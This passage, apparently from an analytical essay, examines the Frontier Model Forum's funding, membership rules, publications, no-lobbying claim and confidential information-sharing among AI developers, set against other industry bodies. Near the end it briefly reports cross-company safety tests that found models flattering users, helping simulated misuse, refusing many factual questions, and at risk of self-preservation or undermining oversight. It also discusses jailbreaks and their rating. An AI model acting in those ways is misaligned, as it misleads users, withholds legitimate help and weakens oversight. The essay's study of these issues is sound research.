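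The FMF reported that it had no whistleblower policy in that first year, so staff who disagreed with the board had little written protection. The lack of a policy is unsurprising because the FMF had only just hired its first employee after the director, and it may have adopted one since.

### Half a million dollars each?

Almost all of the FMF's first-year revenue of $2,001,096 came from membership dues. Revenue rose to $3 million the following year, after Amazon and Meta joined. The FMF publishes no list of fees, but both totals fit a flat fee of $500,000, paid by four companies in the first year and six in the second. The FMF was also owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024. This doesn't prove that the companies pay equally, but it makes fees based on company size look unlikely.

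If the fee is flat, no company has more financial weight than another, and a departure would cost the FMF a sixth of its income. It could probably survive one departure, since in its first year it spent $1,026,420, about half its income, and finished with net assets of $974,676, enough for about eleven months at that rate. Two or three departures together would be much harder to absorb. For companies of this size, $500,000 is too little to be a reason to leave or stay, so a threat to resign would matter mainly because the FMF would lose the company's name and information.

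The FMF was still setting itself up in its first year. Meserole started in October 2023, and the first employee under him started in March 2024. The FMF paid $288,172 to Meserole, its only paid officer, and $80,833 in wages to everyone else. It also spent $202,278 on legal fees and $165,105 on advertising. It has grown since then, and in the two years covered by its annual report, between 55 and 61 percent of its spending went to programs. The report does not give the number of employees. Even if the whole $3 million had gone to salaries, it would have paid for a team that was small compared with any one member's safety departments. The FMF therefore seems mostly unable to gain independence through superior expertise, the route Barnett and Finnemore describe.

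### Who decides which companies may join?

At the launch in July 2023, Google and the other founders opened membership to organizations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and are willing to contribute. They defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, excludes every model that already exists.

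The FMF later adopted a more workable definition of a frontier model. According to its September 2024 page, this is a general-purpose model that outperforms all models widely deployed for at least twelve months. A company can therefore qualify without having the best current model. The FMF says it wanted to include more of the companies able to contribute.

The written safety criteria became more demanding. By June 2025, the FMF required applicants to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Applicants also had to show that their safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a model's deployment, and that they supported third-party evaluations. These criteria test whether a process exists, so a company could meet all of them without ever having delayed a model.

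When Amazon and Meta joined, the FMF announced that both had been required to show a record of building safety measures into development, and that they were deploying frontier models or "actively building toward" them. It didn't publish the evidence or say who had judged it. According to its tax return, voting members have "the exclusive right to appoint members". In context, this may refer only to members of the board. If it also covers admission to the association, the existing companies decide whether a competitor may join. The FMF has published no procedure for checking that members still meet the criteria or for expelling those that don't.

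Applicants must commit to funding the FMF's safety work for at least three years. This criterion could strengthen the staff's position, because a threat to leave should be less convincing during that time. For Amazon and Meta, the three years would run until May 2027. If the founders made the same promise at the launch, theirs expired in July 2026. It isn't public whether a company that left early would have to keep paying.

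### The advisory board

The founders had planned to involve outsiders. In their July 2023 announcement, they promised to establish an advisory board for the new organization "over the coming months" to "help guide its strategy and priorities", with members from diverse backgrounds and perspectives. They also planned to consult civil society and governments on the organization's design.

Ten months later, the FMF was still promising on its website to set up the advisory board over the coming months, but in slightly looser terms. The consultation would now cover the organization's work rather than its design, as originally announced, and the board would be "drawing from" diverse perspectives instead of representing them. By September 2024, the FMF was saying that a "global advisory board" of leaders from academia, civil society and elsewhere "will" inform its work. This was a smaller role than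 the earlier one of guiding strategy, and the FMF was still describing it in the future tense.

The FMF's annual report of December 2025 lists the six company representatives but no advisory board. The governance page of September 2026 describes the executive director and operating board in almost the same words as two years earlier, but the sentence about advisers is gone. The FMF does not explain the omission in either document, and it does not name anyone who ever served as an adviser. It most likely never set up the board, although it could have created and dissolved one between the dates of these documents.

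Members of an advisory board would have had no vote, but they could have asked awkward questions, or resigned and publicly explained why. The FMF hears from outside experts, for example in its working group on AI and biology. But an expert invited to discuss how to test a model for biological risk has no standing to ask why the FMF has published nothing on another subject.

### Outsiders with seats: the Partnership on AI

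The Partnership on AI went much further in including outsiders. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded it in 2016, and its board has included company representatives and people from non-profits and universities. By October 2020 it had more than 100 member organizations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human-rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

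One of these was Access Now, an international organization that defends human rights online. When it joined the Partnership on AI about a year earlier, it insisted that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. In *Artificial intelligence: we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it also called for a balanced mix of business and civil society in policy work. Access Now resigned although the Partnership's membership had that mix.

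In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it thought the members' views differed too radically for the Partnership's publications ever to match that position.

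Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programs for only two years. She told VentureBeat that companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement, and mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a challenge to detect deepfakes. She also claimed progress on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies, so that claim cannot be checked. Joining a technical challenge is also a smaller concession than giving up a product.

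The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition but taken no position on it. Lyons said that it decided case by case where it could have the most impact and wasn't always the best placed to take a stance. Disagreement among its members may also explain the silence. They included Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of the technology, and the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported campaigns to ban it. A forum would be silent when its members disagreed like this, but an independent actor might also be silent to save its credibility for questions it could influence.

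On other issues, the Partnership did take positions. It opposed using algorithms to assess defendants before trial and asked governments to create special visas for AI researchers. Neither position obviously threatened a major product of the founding companies. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its staff's policy papers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the non-profits had won an argument or the companies had never objected.

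An outside member's influence depends on the voting rule. Suppose a human-rights group that wants 10 joins the four companies in the bargaining example, which want 3, 5, 6 and 8. Current practice is at 4. A simple majority is now three out of five, so the company that wants 6 has the deciding vote, and the body can go almost as far as 8. Without the group, it had to stop short of 6. Under unanimity, adding the group changes nothing because the company that wants 3 still blocks every stricter proposal.

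Adding the human-rights group can even make agreement harder. If current practice is at 0, the four companies can unanimously adopt any precaution below 6. But if the group refuses on principle to endorse anything below 7 because it considers that too weak, the five members cannot agree on anything. Access Now took this kind of position on facial recognition when it rejected the risk-based approach that a compromise would probably have taken.

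The Partnership's mixed membership meant that a member with no product to sell could leave and explain publicly what it thought had gone wrong, which the FMF's structure rules out. When Access Now left, the Partnership lost no important source of income, but it lost some of its claim to speak for more than the industry. If Google left the FMF, the public would probably learn about a quarrel between companies, with each side's account shaped by its lawyers.

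### Technical work at one remove from the board

MLCommons, the benchmarking association that the FMF's founders named as a possible partner, includes Google, Meta and Microsoft among its members. Unlike the FMF, it has graded its members' products by name. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which tests how AI models respond to requests for harmful material. A working group with members from industry, universities and civil society chose twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, weapons of mass destruction, privacy and self-harm. MLCommons then sent each model thousands of prompts and used other AI models to judge the answers. It kept many of the prompts secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

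The grades are based on how many unacceptable answers a model gives compared with a reference based on smaller, openly accessible models. "Very good" requires fewer than half as many as the reference, and "poor" means more than three times as many. "Excellent" requires fewer than one unacceptable answer in a thousand, and no model achieved this in the first results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's small Gemma 2 model and one of Microsoft's Phi models were graded "very good". OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model were graded "good".

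Those models are now obsolete, but the method of grading them is still instructive. A company that had agreed to the categories, the prompts and the scale could hardly object when its own model scored a grade below a rival's. Gehring thinks this kind of prior commitment can separate a group's conclusions from its members' immediate interests. Keeping the prompts secret also helped, because a company couldn't know exactly what it was agreeing to be tested on.

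The first results were a fairly mild test of that commitment. The "poor" grade went to OLMo, a research model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The association did not have to tell customers that the main product of any of the largest companies was unsafe. AILuminate also measured how often ordinary chatbots give unacceptable answers, a narrower question than whether a new model is too dangerous to release. A lower grade brought no penalty beyond customers' reactions.

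The Agentic AI Foundation separates funding from technical decisions more explicitly. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched it in December 2025 with one donated project each from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. Anthropic's was the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data. Large funders have seats on a governing board, which controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects. Each project's maintainers keep control of its technical direction.

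A company therefore can't use its dues to buy a change to the protocol, but it can influence the protocol in other ways. Maintainers often work for companies that depend on the project, and an employer can assign more engineers to the features it wants. The governing board also decides which projects the foundation admits and how much it spends on them. Funders who disliked a project's direction could support a competing one without overruling the original project's maintainers.

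Technical staff can also resist funders more easily over software than over safety recommendations. Developers soon notice when a protocol works badly, and because the code is open they can copy it and continue the work elsewhere, which discourages funders from forcing through a bad design. A weak biosafety threshold can look adequate for years, and most of the people best placed to notice the weakness work for the companies that agreed to it. If the FMF gave a separate technical committee control of its thresholds, the committee would need test results that the companies don't publish, and the companies would still decide whether to provide them.

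## What does the Frontier Model Forum say in its own name, and when is it silent?

Outsiders don't know which texts the FMF's board must approve, so they have to judge its independence partly from what it publishes. The table sorts the publications on the FMF's list by type and year, leaving out news items. Issue briefs are short papers on a single subject, technical reports are longer, and the one research update is about nuclear security.

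| Type | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue briefs | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Technical reports | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Public comments | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Testimony to Congress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Research updates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 18 issue briefs, five deal with biology and eight have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. No title includes the name of a bill, a law or a company. The FMF wrote all five comments in reply to a draft or a request from the federal government.

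### Does the FMF ask its members for anything new?

Much of the FMF's work concerns frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' written plans for handling the most extreme risks from their models. A framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice build a chemical weapon, and what the company will do if a model acquires them. In its annual report, the FMF claims "a key role in pioneering" these plans. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, an FMF technical report of 18 June 2025, gives a more modest history, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and the research organization METR started the practice in late 2023. By June 2025 all six members had a framework, and the FMF had contributed mainly by comparing them.

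When a competitor has already released a dangerous model, whether a company's own model needs safeguards can depend on how the company measures risk. Suppose the competitor's model gives amateurs real help with cyberattacks and has few safeguards, and the company's model is equally capable. If the company measures risk against a fixed date, such as 2023, its model is dangerous and needs safeguards. If it measures only the risk its model adds to the world, it can argue that the model adds little because the competitor's is already available. A fixed baseline may put careful companies at a disadvantage, while a moving one allows what the FMF calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one.

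The members had different answers. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk. Meta asked whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible, and Amazon and Microsoft asked whether it provided more help than existing tools could. Google wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic might both relax their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable protections, but each promised to remain more cautious than that competitor.

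The FMF left the question open and said that more harmonized practices would help. It offered "one approach", in which developers commit to safety standards as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information about their safeguards to make this workable. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised more than that. The suggestion could have added to what Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had promised, because a company that counts only new risk may see no reason to match the safeguards on a competing model. But the standard would fall if the rest of the industry became laxer, and no member has to adopt the approach.

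This is weak evidence that the FMF took a position going further than its least demanding member's. The FMF's staff may have added the idea to a survey of what members do, or one of the companies may have proposed it. The FMF also reported an emerging consensus on three kinds of extreme risk: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. But the FMF required little agreement to call this a consensus, since it noted only that each member's framework covered at least two of the three.

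The FMF's other technical reports are also cautious about prescribing anything. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, its August 2025 report on outside testing, describes approaches "used or considered" by various members, states that these are not prescribed standards, and acknowledges that the companies often differ in their aims and methods. The FMF's April 2025 report on testing models for dangerous capabilities also draws mainly on members' practices, but the FMF declined to describe any single company's method in it. A reader can't tell from such wording whether all six companies use a practice or only one has considered it. Rivals can approve a text more easily when it is this vague, but it is then harder for anyone else to use it to hold a company to account.

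The FMF's public comment of 14 March 2025, *FMF Response* (2025), answered a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The FMF asked the government to invest in measuring what AI models can do, take the lead on international standards, and work with foreign testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. It also asked the government to keep supporting tests for national security risks, including at Sandia National Laboratories. In the comment, the FMF made no request of its own members and said nothing about copyright, legal liability or whether federal law should override state AI laws.

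Any of the six companies could easily have agreed to this, since taxpayers would pay for most of it and testing of the companies' models would be voluntary. The comment could still work against them, because a government with expert testers is better able to contradict what a company says about its own model. But the FMF asked only for the means to test models and did not say what should happen if one fails.

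The FMF came closer to a regulatory position in its issue brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The brief distinguishes the voluntary exchange of safety information from formal reports to an authority after something has gone wrong. For formal reports, the FMF wants precise definitions, written with input from the companies that would have to report, and deadlines that leave time for a thorough analysis. It also wants lawmakers to ensure that information a company shares voluntarily doesn't trigger a duty to report.

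The FMF names no law in the brief, but governments were already making rules on the subject. Three weeks later, Representative Delia Ramirez said at a congressional hearing that California and New York had enacted laws requiring developers to report safety incidents (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Most of the FMF's recommendations would make such laws less burdensome for its members. They may also be right, because officials will struggle to find the serious incidents if every odd result counts as one, and a report due before anyone knows what happened will often be wrong.

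The members would have to do little to follow the brief. In it, the FMF advises organizations to prepare for incidents by naming responsible staff and testing their procedures, which large technology companies already do for ordinary security breaches. The FMF may also have had its own interest in the advice. It argues that voluntary channels are usually better suited to near misses and minor events, and it runs one that it hopes to open to more companies. If a government took this advice, the FMF would have more to do. The staff could therefore have written these passages to please the companies, to protect their own project, or because they thought the advice was sound.

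A later release is better evidence that the FMF can add something its members lacked. The FMF's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, online by late November 2026, proposed a common scale for judging the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Each company could have made its own scale, but findings are comparable only if several companies use the same one. Amazon's vice president for cloud security said there had been no agreed method until then.

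The announcement quotes representatives of five members praising the scale, but nobody from Meta. Meta may have objected, or it may not have supplied a quotation in time. Anthropic's representative credited the scale to both the FMF team and the companies' own security experts. The FMF invited public comments until 21 December 2026 and said it would review them "in consultation with our members". The scale helps a company decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but doesn't require it to fix any.

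### The claim not to lobby

On the day the FMF was announced, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be ...*, described it as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby" and reported that the companies had formed it to help craft new regulations. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told him that any attempt by an organization to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. Fagan expected lawmakers to treat the FMF cautiously but also to use it, because the companies knew how their models worked and regulators did not. He thought it was up to policymakers to prevent undue influence.

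OpenAI, Google and Microsoft referred Confino to their press release, and Anthropic did not reply. The FMF later gave a fuller answer on its website, which now says that it provides public benefits and "does not engage in lobbying". US tax law lets business leagues lobby, so the FMF has given up something it could legally do.

The FMF can file public comments without breaking the rule if "lobbying" has its legal meaning. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, the main federal lobbying law, does not count testimony to a congressional committee or written replies to an agency's public request for comments as lobbying. By Fagan's broader definition, the FMF does lobby, because it was trying to influence policy when it told the White House what the government "should" do, even though the White House had asked.

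Meserole made a broader promise when he testified in June 2026, saying he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and would try to inform the debate instead. He then asked Congress for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and recommended that policymakers build on existing channels for sharing information, including the FMF's own, before creating new ones. He also called for action against adversarial distillation, in which a developer breaches another company's terms by training its own model on huge numbers of answers from that company's model. Meserole endorsed no bill, so he arguably kept his promise, but he left little difference between informing Congress and advising it.

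The FMF has a good reason to inform officials rather than lobby them. Meserole told Congress that he had joined the FMF because the public and policymakers would need credible channels for learning about AI capabilities from the industry. Officials are more likely to trust a technical definition from someone who isn't also asking for their vote. The member companies lose little, since each can lobby for itself, and they may gain if officials later base a law on a definition the FMF supplied.

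The 2023 suspicion was therefore partly right. The FMF has tried to influence federal guidance since its first comment, and its views on incident reports, if adopted, would affect how new laws work. But people usually expect a trade lobby to campaign for or against particular bills, and the FMF's publications up to July 2026 include no such campaign.

Meserole also took a position on a factual question, telling the subcommittee that the latest models' skill at finding and exploiting software flaws continued an existing trend and was not a sudden jump. As evidence, he cited researchers who had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a test of software engineering would reach 87 percent a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80 percent, and Anthropic reported 93 percent for its newer Mythos model. Sandra Joyce of Google, testifying beside him, spoke of "a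 critical technological inflection point". The two statements are compatible, but Meserole was evidently not repeating Google's message.

### Where the members disagree

Under the forum model, the FMF should be silent when its members disagree and current practice already falls between what they want. Five recent disputes allow a rough test. SB 1047 was a California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The other two disputes are over the FRONTIER Act, a more recent legislative proposal, and the calls in 2026 to pace AI development.

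The table lists positions that the companies or their leaders took publicly. A dash means that a company's position is not established, though the company may have had one.

| Issue | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI | FMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | – | Cautiously for, after amendments | Against | Against | – | Against | No publication |
| SB 53 | – | For | – | – | – | Wanted compliance with federal or EU arrangements to suffice | No publication |
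| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Signed | No publication |
| FRONTIER Act | – | – | – | – | – | – | No publication |
| Pacing development | – | For | Open to it | Saw no need | – | For | No publication |

In August 2024, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor to oppose it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known call to slow AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Google's position is inferred from Hassabis's proposal for a standards body that could slow the industry if necessary.

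The FMF's list of publications up to July 2026 includes nothing on these disputes, as the forum model predicts. But it includes nothing on any other bill either, and if the FMF never comments on legislation, its silence on SB 1047 and SB 53 reveals little about the effect of disagreement among members. We can't count the FRONTIER Act for or against the prediction without knowing the members' positions on it. Most of the calls to pace development came after the list ends.

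The EU code is a better test because it isn't a bill, and its drafters took comments from companies and outside experts, much as US agencies do. It also covers risk assessment, outside testing and incident reports, which are the FMF's main subjects. Five members signed the code and one refused, and the FMF lists no comment on it. This fits the prediction, although a small American organization may simply have decided to concentrate on Washington.

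Meserole's answers at the June hearing offer a little more evidence. A congressman asked whether the United States needed a strategy for trusted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Hendrix, Meserole replied that the FMF focused on safety and security and that he couldn't speak to "the development side of models". The subject is awkward for the FMF, because Meta has released the weights of many of its models and Anthropic keeps its own closed. Yet in his written testimony, Meserole had warned of the danger when developers openly release models that copy his members' products through adversarial distillation.

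Another congressman asked whether the government's vetting of new models should be mandatory, a question any of the witnesses could answer. Neither Meserole nor Joyce did. When the congressman later asked which agency should do the vetting, Meserole praised the expertise of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation but didn't say whether companies should have to take part. Joyce went slightly further on regulation in general, saying Google believed AI needed it.

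The FMF sometimes publishes its members' disagreements. In its June 2025 technical report, it described their different baselines for measuring risk and left open which to use. This is more useful to outsiders than silence, but still consistent with the FMF being a forum rather than an independent actor.

### Five members sign without the FMF

On 2 December 2026, eight companies backed a US government call for faster adoption of post-quantum cryptography. Press reports had named six of them, but OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* also lists Amazon and Microsoft. The signatories were every FMF member except Meta, plus Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle, which are better known for devices, internet infrastructure and business software than for frontier models. Elon Musk said he had missed the request to include SpaceX.

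In the two-sentence statement, the companies support the government's guidance and say they are helping organizations and governments carry it out. They signed in their own names and didn't mention the FMF, and nothing in the statement suggests it was involved. Encryption is also not closely related to the FMF's usual work.

Even so, the episode shows how easily most of the FMF's members can act together without the FMF. Under a unanimity rule, a refusal by Meta would have blocked an FMF statement, whereas the other five members could sign without Meta. But the organizers may never have asked Meta, or Meta may have missed the request, as Musk did.

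### Other reasons for silence

The FMF's narrow mandate explains some of its silences. The forum has no obvious reason to comment on copyright or encryption, and Meserole could reasonably say that a national strategy for open-weight models was outside its scope. The mandate is a poor explanation for its silence on SB 53 or the EU code, which deal with the same frameworks and incident reports as its own publications.

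Legal caution better explains other gaps. Meserole told the subcommittee that antitrust concerns had made the FMF careful even about discussing how to identify adversarial distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it. Most members share an interest in stopping competitors from copying their models, so disagreement is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The same caution would apply more strongly to an agreement among rivals to slow down, so the FMF could be silent on pacing even if all six companies supported a slowdown.

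The staff may also stay out of disputes deliberately, so that members keep sharing information. In its May 2026 brief, the FMF argued that companies share less when they fear legal trouble or a competitive disadvantage. A director who publicly endorsed SB 53 would have pleased Anthropic, but other members might then have been less willing to share. If the staff stay silent to protect the FMF's work, the FMF is behaving more like an independent actor than a deadlocked forum.

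A bill that all six members openly supported would help distinguish between these explanations. If disagreement keeps the FMF quiet, it should be willing to endorse such a bill, but if it is following its no-lobbying rule or protecting its neutrality, it should still say nothing. Clearer antitrust guidance would be another test. If the FMF then published joint measures against distillation but stayed silent on mandatory vetting, antitrust law would explain only its earlier silence on distillation.

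## What safety information passes between the members?

The FMF's members have had a confidential channel for sharing safety information since March 2025. If a company learns through it of a danger it would otherwise have missed, the FMF has made a difference without taking a position in any public dispute. The FMF has published the channel's main rules, but very little about what the companies have sent through it.

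### The agreement of March 2025

The FMF passed on warnings informally before its members signed an information-sharing agreement. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the FMF helped notify their counterparts at the other companies, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Those warnings drew on material the two companies were publishing anyway. Unpublished findings needed firmer rules, so the FMF spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define what rivals could share and set up legal protections. It announced on 28 March 2025 that all its members had signed the agreement.

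The agreement lets a member send a report but doesn't oblige it to. Meserole called it a "side agreement" in his testimony to Congress, which suggests that a company could in principle belong to the FMF without signing it. The table lists the information the agreement covers, as defined in the FMF's May 2026 brief. The last column is an inference about what a company might lose by sending a report.

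| Category | The FMF's examples | Likely cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities: flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned training data | High if the flaw is in the sender's own model |
| Threats: attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, their routes of attack, signs of an intrusion | Low, because the culprit is an outsider |
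| Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; autonomous action | High if the model is unreleased, because rivals learn how far it has got |

A company may use the information it receives only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, it can train its model to close a known safety gap, design a new test, or look for the same flaw in its own systems. It isn't supposed to use a rival's report to build a more attractive product. This limit would be hard to enforce, because engineers who read about a dangerous capability in a competitor's unreleased model also learn that the capability is possible, and they can't forget this when they plan their next model.

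The FMF's staff wrote the protocols and set up the legal and technical systems for exchanging reports in confidence. According to the FMF's *Progress Update* of February 2026, they have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous ends. They therefore probably see at least some of what the companies send, which would give them the kind of informational advantage that Barnett and Finnemore describe. But the FMF hasn't published the agreement, and it isn't public whether every report passes through the staff, whether a sender can stay anonymous, or what happens to a company that misuses a report.

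Only members can use the channel. In February 2026 the FMF said it intended to try voluntary sharing with other companies, starting with frontier developers. It was still working on this in May. xAI and Nvidia would be obvious candidates. Governments don't have access either, although the FMF hopes to explore "appropriate information sharing" with them. Meserole told Congress that many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government. An official could therefore hear about a flaw from one company without learning that three others have found the same flaw in their models.

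### What the companies have shared

According to the February update, members had "successfully shared" information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. By May the FMF credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example of an improvement and didn't say how many reports members had shared. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since anyone who reads a detailed description of a jailbreak may be able to use it. But the FMF could safely publish the number of reports each year and how many of the six companies sent them, so that readers could see how widely the channel is used.

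The best-documented information sharing concerns the copying of members' models. According to a Bloomberg story of 6 April 2026, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect adversarial distillation. Most of the story rests on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

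This account and Meserole's later account of the FMF's legal caution about distillation can both be true if the companies were exchanging some signs of copying while their lawyers kept the discussion narrow. Neither account shows how much information the companies shared or whether it helped anyone catch a copier.

Distillation is a safety problem because the copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards, and it is also a commercial problem. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials estimate that it costs Silicon Valley's AI developers billions of dollars a year in profit. OpenAI was already complaining to Congress about Chinese copying, so it had a reason to publicize this use of the channel. It would have had much less reason to publicize a report on a flaw in its own model, so this example doesn't establish that the companies cooperate most readily when their revenue is at stake.

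### Why would a company report its own failures?

Fear of helping a competitor can alone stop companies from sharing safety information, as a simple example with illustrative payoffs shows. Developers A and B have each found a flaw in their own model. Receiving the other's report raises a developer's payoff by 3, because the developer can then check its own systems for the same flaw. Sending a report lowers the sender's payoff by 2.

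| | B reports | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 3 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

When developer A or B reports safety information, the sender loses 2 and the other gains 3. If B reports, A gets 3 by withholding and only 1 by reporting. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 2 by reporting. A is therefore better off withholding whatever B does, and so is B. Both end up with 0, although each would have got 1 if both had reported. With six developers, more is lost when one withholds, because a single report would give its five rivals a total benefit of 15. The sender would still lose 2 by reporting, so it has the same reason to withhold.

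Reciprocity can solve this if the developers expect to meet again. If each permanently stops reporting once the other withholds, reporting brings 1 in every round, while withholding brings 3 once and nothing afterwards. When the chance of another round is always *p*, reporting brings an average total of 1/(1 − *p*), which is at least 3 if *p* is two-thirds or more.

A member can retaliate against another for withholding safety information only if it notices. A company that sends no reports for six months may be hiding a flaw, or it may not have found one. Retaliation is also harder to target among six companies than between two, since a member that stops reporting to punish one rival also withholds information from the four that did nothing wrong.

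Anonymity reduces what a company loses by reporting a flaw, say from 2 to 0.5, because rivals can't use the flaw as a selling point if they don't know whose model has it. A company is still slightly better off withholding in a single round, and members can't punish it for silence if they never know who has reported. Anonymity may also fail in such a small group, because a detailed account of a model's behavior will often reveal who made it.

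A trusted secretariat could hide the sender's name from the other members while tracking who contributes. If the staff gave access only to contributors, a company that withheld would get 0 instead of 3. A would then report if it expected B to report, but would still withhold if it expected B to withhold, so the rule can keep an exchange going but not start one. The staff would also have to reject trivial reports sent only to keep access, and be willing to cut off a company that probably pays a sixth of their budget. The FMF has not disclosed such a rule.

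A company loses little by warning others about a hostile user, and it may benefit when they catch the same user. One would therefore expect members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about attackers more freely than information about their own failures. The distillation reports fit that expectation, but one case is not enough to confirm it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

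In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the safeguards outside the models relaxed. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, self-preservation, and the ability to undermine oversight. It found that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. Every model from either company except o3 was sometimes too eager to agree with the user.

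OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's models refused less often but made more factual errors.

The companies avoided much of the problem in the payoff table. They published their findings at the same time, so neither had to disclose first. They tested models that customers could already use, so neither had to reveal what it was about to release. And each company tested the other's models, so neither could leave its own models' failures out of the report on them.

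The results don't rank the models fairly, because each company chose tests it had developed in-house, often with its own models in mind. Findings that went against the tester's interests are more credible, such as Anthropic's judgment that two of OpenAI's models were at least as well behaved as its own. The models are now obsolete, but the exercise showed that two rivals could agree to publish criticism of each other's products without a secretariat as an intermediary.

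### A flaw in a fellow member's model

In June 2026, Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. Both companies had signed the FMF's agreement, and Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. According to unnamed sources cited by Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that other developers' models worried him too.

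The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable four days after its release. Officials sent Anthropic a letter at about 5:30 on a Friday evening, and users had lost access to the model by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple.

The FMF lists jailbreaks among its examples of information to share, but it isn't publicly known whether Amazon told Anthropic or the FMF before it told the government. The government may also have asked for Amazon's opinion. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't disclose the details. The agreement is voluntary, so Amazon could go straight to officials without breaking it. Still, the episode probably made every member more nervous about admitting a flaw, since one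 report had led to a rival's best model being taken off the market within days.

Amazon and Anthropic had no common way to measure how serious the jailbreak was. When Anthropic brought Fable back, it published a draft scale it was developing with industry partners. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. A technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets no points for being easy to find, so reporting a jailbreak privately can lower its rating.

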